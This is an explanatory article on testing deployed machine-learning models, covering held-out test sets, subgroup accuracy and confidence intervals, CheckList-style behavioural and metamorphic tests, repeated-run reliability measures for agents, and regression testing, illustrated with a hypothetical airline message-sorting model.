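# Testing deployed machine-learning models with behavioural tests, subgroup analysis and online experiments

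## Why average accuracy hides failures

Machine-learning models are programs that derive their behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Nobody can read such a program and work out what it will do with a particular email, X-ray or loan application, so developers run it on inputs and check the results. They test it on stored data before release and test it again after release, when people depend on it. They usually summarise the results with an aggregate metric, such as accuracy, which averages the model's performance over a whole test set. A model can have a high average and still fail on particular kinds of input, for particular groups of people, or once its users start to respond to it. Methods for finding these failures include tests of specific behaviours, separate results for subgroups, trials on recorded traffic and randomised experiments on live users.

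### The held-out test set

Developers start with labelled data, meaning inputs with the right answers recorded. They train the model on one part and keep back another, called the held-out test set. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes this as a simple trick that machine learning depends on, in which developers may do anything they like with the training data and then rank the resulting models on the test set. They need separate test data because a model can memorise its training examples and score well on them without doing well on new ones. Many teams keep a third part, the validation set, for choosing between versions of a model. If they made those choices on the test set, the chosen model's test score would be too favourable.

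The average itself has a simple form, which Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, set out. For an input x with right answer y, a loss function L records how bad the model's output f(x) is. What developers want to know is the average loss over all the inputs the model will meet in use. Since they cannot have all of those, they take the average over N held-out cases:

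estimated loss = [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + L(y₂, f(x₂)) + … + L(y_N, f(x_N))] / N

If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the average loss is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. Baygin and colleagues say that an estimate from held-out cases is meaningful only if those cases reasonably represent actual use.

A hypothetical airline uses a model to sort customer messages into queues for refunds, baggage, booking changes and urgent help. Staff label 2,500 held-out messages with the right queue, and the model sorts 2,375 of them correctly, an accuracy of 95%. One hundred of the messages (4%) are in Spanish, and the model sorts 70 of those correctly.

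### Small slices carry small weights

A slice is any subset of the data whose members share a property, such as language, camera type or topic. If the slices do not overlap and together cover the whole test set, overall accuracy is the sum of each slice's share of the data times the accuracy on that slice:

overall accuracy = (share₁ × accuracy₁) + (share₂ × accuracy₂) + …

For the airline, with a standing for the unknown accuracy on all the other messages:

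0.95 = (0.04 × 0.70) + (0.96 × a)

This gives a = 0.922 / 0.96, or about 96%. The overall accuracy of 95% is therefore close to what English-speaking customers get, but 25 points above what Spanish-speaking customers get. Suppose an earlier version of the model sorted 90 of the 100 Spanish messages correctly and was as accurate as the new version on English messages. The new version makes three times as many mistakes in Spanish, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 points, from 95.8% to 95.0%.

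The "disparity ratio" measures this imbalance by dividing a slice's share of the errors by its share of the data. The airline's model makes 125 errors, 30 of them in Spanish, so the Spanish slice has 4% of the messages but 24% of the errors, a ratio of 6. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) uses this ratio to study systems that inflect Japanese verbs. Two systems scored about 98% overall, but their errors clustered in a few uncommon verb classes. Retraining from five random starting points gave averages near 97%, so the high score was stable, but that didn't mean the systems performed equally well across verb classes.

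Accuracy also gives every error the same weight, however serious the consequences. Misfiling a question about a lost umbrella counts the same as misfiling a plea from a traveller stranded overnight. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a medical example in which a model for reading scans can have high overall accuracy yet consistently miss a rare but aggressive type of cancer.

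The strongest models of late 2026 show the same unevenness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers on four tries at each of the four variants, sixteen in all, the average success rate fell to 85.8%. A model that was right 97% of the time and erred purely at random would answer all sixteen correctly only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The measured rate is well above that, so the errors must be concentrated in particular questions. Across all the models, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. These rates do not carry over to everyday use, because the researchers built the test from questions that at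 least one earlier model had got wrong.

### How much a slice's figure can vary

The airline's 70% comes from 100 Spanish messages, and another 100 would give a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval expresses how different. For a proportion p measured on n independent cases, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formulas:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

95% confidence interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

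The standard error here is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100), or about 0.046, and 1.96 times that is about 0.09, so the airline should read its result as 70%, give or take 9 points. If it drew many such samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

The overall accuracy of 95%, measured on 2,500 messages, has a margin of only about 0.9 points, but it is still poorly suited to detecting the Spanish decline. If the airline scored the old and new versions on separate samples of that size, the margin on the difference would be about 1.2 points, which is larger than the 0.8-point fall in overall accuracy. On the Spanish messages alone, the fall is 20 points with a margin of about 11. The airline can do better by scoring both versions on the same messages and analysing the difference message by message, as Miller recommends. That might reveal the overall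 drop, but it would not show which group of messages caused it.

Measuring accuracy precisely on a small slice takes many labelled cases. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many, so the airline would need 400 Spanish messages to get within about 4.5 points. Because Spanish messages are 4% of traffic, staff would have to label some 10,000 messages drawn at random, unless they searched specifically for Spanish ones. Estimates for finer slices are even less precise. *Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example of 16 loan applicants on which a model is 81% accurate. The model is right for all seven women, 67% of the nine men, and 50% of the four men aged 30 to 50. That 50% is two right answers out of four, which is compatible with almost any true accuracy.

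The simple formula also understates uncertainty on small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with a known true accuracy and found that nominal 95% intervals from 100 cases contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software computes, or a Bayesian equivalent. The correction is slight for 70 right out of 100, where the Wilson interval runs from about 60% to 78%, but it matters more when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. For 20 right out of 20, the simple formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval extends down to 84%.

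Both methods assume that cases are independent. Ten messages from one stranded family count as closer to one independent case than to ten. The standard error tripled when Miller allowed for such grouping in a reading test with several questions per passage.

### Gaps that the test set shares with the training data

The airline's test set contains Spanish messages in their true proportion, but a test set can also lack a kind of input altogether. Developers usually split one collection of data at random into training and test sets, so whatever the collection missed is missing from both. Suppose the airline gathered all its messages from a web form, and customers later begin dictating messages into a phone app. Dictated messages have a share of zero in the sum above, so the model could get every one of them wrong without changing its test score. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) raised this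 objection to held-out accuracy in *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced CheckList, a method for writing behavioural tests. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on evaluating language systems and lists random splits that give optimistic scores among the field's recurring concerns.

A model's accuracy on internal data can hide weaker performance on data from elsewhere. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a model's AUC, which is the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a random person with diabetes than to a random person without. The AUC was 0.794 on internal data and 0.717 on an outside dataset. Of the people the model flagged, 43.8% had diabetes in the internal data and 22.3% in the outside data. Differences between the datasets explain some of the decline. Diabetes was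 rarer in the outside data (13.3% of people against 18.5%), which by itself lowers the share of flagged people who have it. One dataset also identified diabetes from laboratory results, while the other relied on people's own reports. A hospital that bought the model because of its internal score would still have seen the lower figures.

A careless split between training and test data can also make the test too easy. If one customer's messages appear in both sets, the test measures how well the model handles customers it has already seen. Baygin and colleagues advise first deciding what will be new when the model is in use, such as a message, a customer or a whole airport, and then holding out entire units of that kind.

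### Users who respond to the model

A held-out test treats the inputs as fixed. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of theory on predictions that change what they predict, says that, until recently, the standard mathematics of machine learning assumed a model does not influence its own data. A deployed model often does influence its data. If the airline keeps misrouting Spanish messages, half of the customers who write them might give up and telephone instead. The test set would then have 50 Spanish messages instead of 100, and overall accuracy would rise from 95.0% to 95.5%, although the model had not improved and the service had got worse.

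People also decide what to tell a model and what to do with its reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK, which tested three 2024-generation language models on ten medical scenarios. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group who could use any method they liked and mostly searched the internet. Transcripts showed that many people left out symptoms, and many did not take up a correct suggestion from the model. Newer models may be better at drawing out the missing details, but a test that gives the model a complete description cannot measure this.

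### Graders, offline tests and online tests

Each message in a sorting task has one right answer, but a chatbot can reply to an angry passenger in many acceptable ways, so comparing its reply with a stored answer is not enough to mark it. Developers use a grader, a program that judges whether another model's output is acceptable. Some graders are ordinary code that looks for an exact string or checks that a refund appears in the database. Others are language models with written marking instructions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes code graders as fast, cheap and reproducible but liable to reject valid answers in an unexpected form. Language-model graders can handle free text, but they cost more and their verdicts vary between runs, and the guide advises checking those verdicts against human experts' judgements.

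A faulty grader can make a score wrong. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. One problem was that the grader expected "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". With the test repaired and less restrictive software around the model, the score was 95%. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to grade answers to their easy questions, then had another company's model review the answers marked wrong. The reviewer flagged only 3% of these as possibly right. They reviewed only failures, so the check does not cover wrong answers that the grader accepted. Personal preferences are harder to grade than facts. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four language-model graders could predict which parts of a personalised research tool had dissatisfied its users, and none did better than always giving the more common answer.

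All the tests so far, except the study with human participants, are offline evaluations, meaning that no user sees the output of the candidate model (the one being considered for release). Offline tests are easy to repeat and cannot harm customers. In an online experiment, the candidate model serves real users and the team measures the effects. This is most often done with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the current or the candidate model. Online experiments can take days or weeks, and any harm they cause affects real people.

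A model can behave differently when researchers query it directly than when people use it through their own accounts. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini to paste fixed questions into their own accounts, where the systems can draw on personal history. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of answers to the researchers' direct queries and in 35% of answers from users' accounts. The study did not measure what happened to the users afterwards, so it does not show which setting served people better.

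Users also provide evidence through unsolicited complaints and bug reports. Anthropic cautions that such reports are sparse and skewed towards severe problems. They therefore cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, but they can reveal faults that no one thought to test for.

| Kind of evidence | Question it answers | In the airline's case |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed tests | Does the model get one stated behaviour right? | Does a refund request stay in the refund queue when only the city name changes? |
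| Labelled data split by subgroup | How accurate is the model for each group? | What share of Spanish messages reaches the right queue? |
| Recorded traffic | What would the candidate do with the inputs that users already send? | On last week's messages, where do the old and new versions disagree? |
| Randomised experiments | What changes for users because of the candidate? | Do fewer customers have to write a second time? |
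| Incident reports | What has gone wrong that nobody tested for? | Which complaints trace back to a misrouted message? |

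## How behavioural tests are built

A behavioural test checks a stated behaviour, such as "changing the city in a refund request does not change its queue". The tester builds inputs to check that behaviour, whereas a held-out test set contains whatever inputs the developers happened to collect. The tester then runs the model on these inputs and examines only its outputs, which software engineers call black-box testing. This requires no access to the model's code or training data, so the airline can run the same tests on a model it trained itself and on one it rents from a supplier.

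### The oracle problem

A tester needs a procedure for deciding whether an output is correct, which software engineers call a test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe the difficulty of automating oracles as a bottleneck for the field. Programs can generate thousands of test inputs, but without a precise specification of the correct outputs, a person has to check each output.

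Sometimes a person cannot check the answer either. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. Anyone can check that the route exists, but it is hard to confirm that there is no shorter one. They propose running the program again on a related input. If every road runs in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program returns 34 one way and 31 the other, the tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the true distance. The check does not work in a network with one-way streets, because the two distances can differ.

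Language models make it even harder to tell whether an output is correct, as Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies. A question can have many acceptable answers, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and developers often state their requirements as vaguely as "be helpful". Testers can get round the problem in two ways, both of which CheckList uses. They can write inputs so simple that the right answer is obvious, or they can compare the model's outputs on related inputs.

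### The CheckList grid

Ribeiro and colleagues designed CheckList for models that process language. A team draws a grid with capabilities as rows and types of test as columns, then tries to fill each cell with one or more tests. The suggested capabilities include vocabulary, robustness to typos, names of people and places, the order of events, negation and working out who did what to whom. Teams add others that their task requires.

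A minimum functionality test is a set of short inputs whose right answers the author knows in advance, like a unit test in software. If a model labels airline messages as positive, negative or neutral, it should label "The food is not poor" as positive or neutral. Real messages usually contain several clues, so a model can often label them correctly from a word like "terrible" while ignoring the grammar. Keeping the test sentence short removes the other clues.

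An invariance test changes an input in a way that should not affect the output. Ribeiro and colleagues took real tweets addressed to airlines and replaced the place names. Changing "Canada" to "Cuba" in a request for flights doesn't change how happy the customer is, so the predicted sentiment should stay the same.

A directional expectation test changes an input in a way that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its predicted sentiment more positive. Almost any edit shifts a model's scores slightly, so the researchers counted a directional test as failed only if the score moved the wrong way by more than 0.1.

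The hypothetical airline's grid for its message-sorting model might begin like this:

| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "I don't want a refund, just a later flight" goes to booking changes | Change "don't" to "do not": same queue | Add "I no longer need a refund": refund score does not rise |
| Place names | "My suitcase went to Oslo" goes to baggage | Change Oslo to Lima: same queue | |
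| Order of events | "My lost bag has arrived. Can I fly home later?" goes to booking changes | | |
| Urgency (added by the airline) | "I am stranded at the gate" goes to urgent help | Add "Thanks!": same queue | Add "I am stranded tonight": urgent score does not fall |

Invariance and directional tests need no labels, so the airline can run them on any messages it has stored. Minimum functionality tests need labels, but a test writer can often use one label for a batch of similar sentences.

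### Templates, word lists and perturbations

Testers produce these batches with templates. In CheckList, a template is a sentence with gaps, such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", and each gap has a list of possible words or phrases. The software generates every combination. It also uses a language model to suggest words for the lists. For "I really ___ the flight", the model suggests words such as "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive and negative.

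For invariance and directional tests, the tester writes a perturbation, a piece of code that edits existing messages. One perturbation swaps two neighbouring letters to imitate a typo, and another replaces people's names. Perturbations are harder to write than single test sentences, but each can edit thousands of messages.

Suppose the airline tests a sentiment model on sentences that combine four negations, five positive verbs and six nouns. That gives 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 sentences, such as "I can't say I enjoyed the flight". The model should label them all negative. If it gets 18 wrong, its failure rate is 18/120 = 15%.

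This 15% is the model's failure rate on the template's sentences. Its failure rate on customers' messages, even those with a negation, could be different. The calculation gives every combination equal weight, but customers use some phrases far more than others, and many that the author never thought of. Suppose all 18 failures are among the 30 sentences that begin "I can't say I". The model then fails on 60% of those and on none of the other 90. If the author had left that phrase out, the failure rate would have been zero. If one real message in 1,000 contains the phrase, and the model fails on 60% of those too, the fault adds only 0.06 percentage points to its overall error rate. The test is still useful because it shows the airline which phrase the model misreads. To learn how often this affects customers, the airline needs a random sample of real messages.

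### Metamorphic relations

Invariance and directional tests are both examples of a metamorphic relation, a rule saying how a model's outputs should be related when its inputs are related in a given way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define it as an implication. For a model f and two or more inputs x₁, …, xₙ:

R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

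If the input relation R_in holds, the output relation R_out should hold too. For the invariance test on city names:

- R_in: x₂ is x₁ with one city replaced by another
- R_out: f(x₂) = f(x₁)

For the directional test, let s(x) be the model's score for positive sentiment:

- R_in: x₂ is x₁ with "You are lame." added
- R_out: s(x₂) ≤ s(x₁) + 0.1

A minimum functionality test compares a single output with a known answer, so it is not a metamorphic relation. Some metamorphic relations involve more than two inputs. For example, if a model labels questions A and B as duplicates, and A and C as duplicates, it should also label B and C as duplicates.

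When a model violates a valid relation, at least one of its outputs is wrong, though the test does not show which. A model can also satisfy the relation with wrong outputs. For example, a model that sent every message to the refunds queue would pass every invariance test in the airline's grid, and only the minimum functionality tests would reveal the errors.

Whether a relation is valid depends on the task. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should not alter a label of positive, negative or neutral. If the model predicted a rating from one to five stars, a change would be reasonable. Similarly, replacing Paris with Denver should not move a message to a different queue, but it might change how much compensation the passenger can claim. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that an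 apparent failure counts only if the edited input still tests the intended behaviour and the response violates the requirement.

Automated tools have to make both judgements without human help. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a tool that applies 36 relations from a catalogue of 191. Ordinary code makes simple edits such as adding spaces, and a language model writes paraphrases. The tool compares free-text answers by computing a similarity score, and by default it treats answers that score 0.8 or more as the same. In one test, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was asked to answer a question about glaciers from a short passage that did not contain the answer. It correctly replied "unknown", but replied "cirque" when the tool added spaces to the input. Similarity scores are a crude measure, since "your refund is approved" and "your refund is not approved" share nearly all their words.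 *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) adds an automatic check that a rewritten input has kept its meaning. False alarms are still common, and the next section returns to them.

### When no test fails

Suppose a model passes all n cases in a test. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

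(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact formula for small medical trials, where researchers may take an absence of side effects as proof of safety. If the airline draws 300 messages at random, changes the city in each and finds that none moves to a different queue, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate for this edit is below 1% (3/300). To lower the bound to 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 messages without a failure.

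The rule does not suit the 120 template sentences, because they reuse the same 15 words and phrases and so are not independent. If the model had passed them all, the rule would give a bound of 3/120, or 2.5%. But if success depends only on the negation, the template really contains four cases, and the exact formula gives a bound of 53%. Even that bound is a poor guide to the failure rate in traffic, because the author did not choose the four negations at random from those that customers use.

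A finding of no failures is also only as reliable as the grader. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harms when it reports none.

### Models whose answers vary

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can pass a test once and fail the same test the next time. If it passes in 97% of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that it passes all of five runs is 0.97⁵, or about 86%, and the chance that it passes all of twenty is about 54%.

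*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. That suits programming tasks in which automatic checks can pick out the attempt that works, but a customer who asks for a refund needs the first attempt to work. If a task succeeds in c of n recorded runs, the estimates are:

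pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. If the airline's chatbot completes a refund in 8 of 10 runs, its pass^5 on that task is 56/252, or 22%. Its pass@5 is 100%, because only two runs failed and any five must include a success. Raising the observed 80% to the fifth power would give 33%, but this method overestimates pass^5 on average.

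The two measures differ greatly for recent models. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, at 66.5%, and completed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would almost never have completed a given task 20 times in a row, so it must be reliable on about half the tasks and much weaker on the rest. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

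A team with a limited budget has to choose between running more tasks and repeating the same ones. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how each affects the uncertainty of the average success rate. For M tasks with N runs each, their result amounts to:

variance = (τ² + σ²/N) / M

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rate across tasks, and σ² is the average variance between runs of the same task. Adding runs per task shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both. Suppose the average success rate is 70%, with a standard deviation of 30 points between tasks, so τ² is 0.09 and σ² is 0.12. Running 100 tasks 20 times each gives a standard error of 3.1 points. Running 400 tasks once each gives 2.3 points with a fifth as many runs. The airline would still need repeated runs to measure pass^k, but they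 can't correct for test tasks that differ from what customers ask for.

### Open-ended replies and agents

Some chatbots are agents, meaning they can also look up records and change bookings. Testers start with a written specification of what an agent must and must not do, such as a company's refund policy or a developer's published claims about a model. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* describes a system that turns published safety claims into black-box tests, and *SpecEval* (2025) evaluates models against specifications of their behaviour.

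Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaT²*, show how a single rule becomes a test. They use an airline agent from a successor to τ-bench, whose policy requires all flights in a reservation to have the same cabin class. A customer with two business-class flights may therefore move both to economy, but not just one. The test of the forbidden request has these parts:

- **Goal:** check whether the agent allows mixed cabin classes in one reservation.
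- **User's messages:** ask the agent to look up the reservation, then ask to move only the first flight to economy.
- **Success criterion:** the agent states that the policy does not allow this.
- **Failure criterion:** the agent states that the policy allows it.
- **Limit:** two turns of conversation.

A language-model grader reads the conversation and returns pass, fail or inconclusive. The airline would also want a test in which the customer moves both flights, because an agent that refused every request would pass the first test.

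Li and colleagues check the database after each conversation, because the conversation alone cannot show whether the agent did what it said. For a refund, one check might confirm that the refund exists, another that the amount is right, and another that no other customer's record has changed. The agent can take any valid route, but it passes only if every check succeeds. In many failed runs, the agent had made valid changes to the database and ended the conversation normally, so neither a plausible reply nor a working command was good evidence of success. A second language model plays the customer and reveals some details only if the agent asks for them. Each run starts with a fresh copy of the database so that one attempt cannot affect the next.

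Metamorphic relations also work for agents. If a tester rewords the customer's opening message, the agent should leave the database in the same final state. Because agents vary between runs, a single mismatch may be due to chance, so the tester should compare success rates over many runs of each wording.

### Tests written by language models

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, a tool that uses a language model, then GPT-3, to do much of the work of thinking up tests. AdaTest starts from a few tests on one topic. It puts about seven of them into a prompt, and GPT-3 writes dozens of similar ones. AdaTest runs these on the model under test and sorts them by how badly the model fails. The user looks at the top few, rejects any with a wrong expected answer and keeps the good ones, which go into the next prompt.

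After several rounds, AdaTest's suggestions move towards the model's weak points. In one session, the user began with "This is not good", which a sentiment model gave no chance of being positive. The model gave "I didn't think the pizza was any good" a 28% chance and, later in the session, gave "I didn't think the eggs were very good" a 94% chance. Because AdaTest searches for failures, the share of its tests that fail is an even poorer guide to how often the model fails on real traffic than a template's failure rate.

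*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes AdaTest++, which shows the topics as a tree, suggests new topics separately from new tests and lets users answer "Not sure" when they cannot judge an output. AdaT², from a different research group, automates most of the user's work. A language model first holds exploratory conversations with the agent and extracts rules from the agent's replies, such as its explanations for refusing a request. The system then combines a rule with an instruction, such as "omit one required input", to produce a test that may not meet the rule's conditions. In one experiment, 126 rules and 91 instructions made 11,466 possible pairs, but a run could try only 400, so the system learned during the run which instructions tended to produce usable tests and expose failures.

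Lin and colleagues had another language model check the tests against the agent's policy, code and database. It classified 74% to 88% of them as valid, depending on the type of business. An invalid test might assume a booking that does not exist or require behaviour that the policy does not, so a team has to screen the tests before using them. The method also relies on the agent usually following its policy. If the agent consistently misstates a rule, the system may extract the misstatement and test for it. An airline can avoid this by writing the rules from its own policy or checking them against it.

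### Rerunning tests after a change

A team can rerun its set of tests, called a suite, whenever it changes the model, the prompt, the policy or the agent's tools. This helps it catch regressions, which are behaviours that used to work and no longer do. Lin and colleagues tested their suites by planting eight policy faults in the airline agent and eight in a retail agent. The suites detected all eight airline faults but only four of the retail ones. Suites from an earlier system, with fewer than a third as many tests, detected five airline faults and two retail faults.

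When outputs vary, some tests will change from pass to fail by chance. To account for this, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) runs every task several times and counts it as solved only if all the runs succeed. It then applies McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose status has changed. Suppose the airline's new agent fails 12 tasks that the old one solved and solves 3 that the old one failed. If the versions were equally good, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time. The airline would therefore have good reason to suspect a regression, and could examine the 12 newly failed tasks to look for the cause.

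In *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems*, Liang (2026) proposes that teams write the tests before they change the system, block the release if a critical test fails, and turn every failure that reaches users into a permanent test. Liang offers no experiment to show that this leads to better systems, but keeping past failures as tests takes little work. If a customer complains that a dictated message went to the wrong queue, the airline can add that message and some variations to its test suite.

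Developers can also tune a system to its test suite until the results are no longer informative, so Liang recommends keeping a set of tests hidden from developers and replacing it regularly. The problem is worst when developers train the model on the tests themselves. Ribeiro and Lundberg did this to stop a sentiment model from labelling neutral statements about immigration as negative. The retrained model wrongly labelled "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. It could have passed all the original tests despite this fault, because they contained only statements that it should not label negative. The researchers found the fault by running AdaTest again.

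## What behavioural tests have found and missed

### Sentiment models in 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test three sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in late 2019, and two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. They had trained the research models on film reviews, and the models scored 92.7% and 94.8% on held-out data. The table gives failure rates, with an example of each test.

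| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" is positive or neutral | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" is positive or neutral | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" is positive | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| Changing a place name leaves the sentiment alone | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
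| Adding an insult does not make the sentiment more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

About 18% of the film reviews in the researchers' validation data contained a negation, and BERT labelled 91.5% of those correctly. Measuring accuracy separately on these reviews would therefore not have shown that BERT nearly always fails when the negation comes at the end of the sentence.

Behavioural tests found similar faults in models that detect duplicate questions. BERT and RoBERTa were both about 91% accurate on a benchmark for this task, which is better than people do. But BERT failed 98% of tests that paired questions like "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" with the same question using "before", and RoBERTa failed 34%.

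### Do testers find more with CheckList?

Ribeiro and colleagues invited the team behind Microsoft's service to a session of about five hours. The team already had its own tests for negation and added new examples to its benchmarks after each round of fixes. In the session, it thought of about 30 CheckList tests, ran about 20 with the researchers' help, and found many faults it had not known about, though the paper does not give a number. The session had no comparison group, so the team might have found some of these faults in five hours of concentrated testing without CheckList.

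A second study did have a comparison group. Eighteen people with experience in natural language processing had two hours each, including instructions, to test how well BERT identified duplicate questions. Six worked unaided, six received CheckList's list of capabilities, and six received both the list and the template tools.

| Average per person | Unaided | Capability list | List and templates |
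|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain appeared when participants were given the list. Templates multiplied the cases per test by about 40 but added an average of only 0.7 faults per participant, a difference too small to establish with six people in each group. Participants rated the severity of the faults they found, but someone who had written no tests later gave nearly identical ratings overall.

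### Half a million metamorphic tests

Cho and colleagues ran the largest study of metamorphic relations on language models. They collected 191 relations from 44 earlier papers and applied 36 of these relations to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, which date from 2023 and 2024. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, labelling sentiment, and naming the relationship between two things in a text.

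In 561,267 tests, the outputs violated the relation being tested 18% of the time on average. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%. The rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%, so the average depends as much on the choice of relations as on the models.

The original inputs came from labelled datasets, which allowed the researchers to compare the two ways of testing:

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
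|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The models got the original input wrong in about 37% of tests, and the metamorphic test missed the error in nearly three-quarters of those cases (27/37).

In another 11% of tests, the original answer was right but the edit produced a violation. The paper's introduction gives this figure as 11% of failures, but its results show that it is 11% of all tests. In these cases, metamorphic testing flags a problem that a labelled test of the original input would miss, although some are false alarms. A team with labels could find many of the same faults without metamorphic relations, by checking the model's answer to the edited input against the original label when the edit should not change the answer. Metamorphic tests are therefore most useful on inputs that nobody has labelled.

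Three of the researchers examined 967 of the violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. They drew equal numbers from each combination of model, task and relation, so the share among all violations could be somewhat different. (The introduction gives the number examined as 937 and describes a rate of "around 60%" as both true and false positives, but the results section shows that it is the share of real faults.)

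The tests behind all 99,099 violations in one set of results were rerun nine more times. Only 28% of the violations recurred on every run, and 62% appeared in at least six of the ten runs. Comparing a single run before a change with a single run after it would therefore be a poor check for regressions.

### Consistency in current models

Models have improved greatly since these studies, and the best now handle simple negated sentences correctly. *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of easy questions from November 2026, measures how consistently current models answer. Kelly and colleagues ran each of the 544 questions six times on each model to estimate how often several tries would all succeed. The last column below gives this estimate for sixteen tries at a family of four related questions.

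| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All sixteen tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's first three scores are almost equal, which means it usually gets a given question right every time or wrong every time. Its score falls to 92.4% mainly because of the related questions, not repetition. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller and faster model, often changes its answer between runs.

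Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because at least one of the sixteen tries succeeds in nearly every family of questions. This standard is lenient because one right answer to any of the four questions is enough. In their own breakdown, about half of the shortfall in the last column comes from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and asking again would not help with those.

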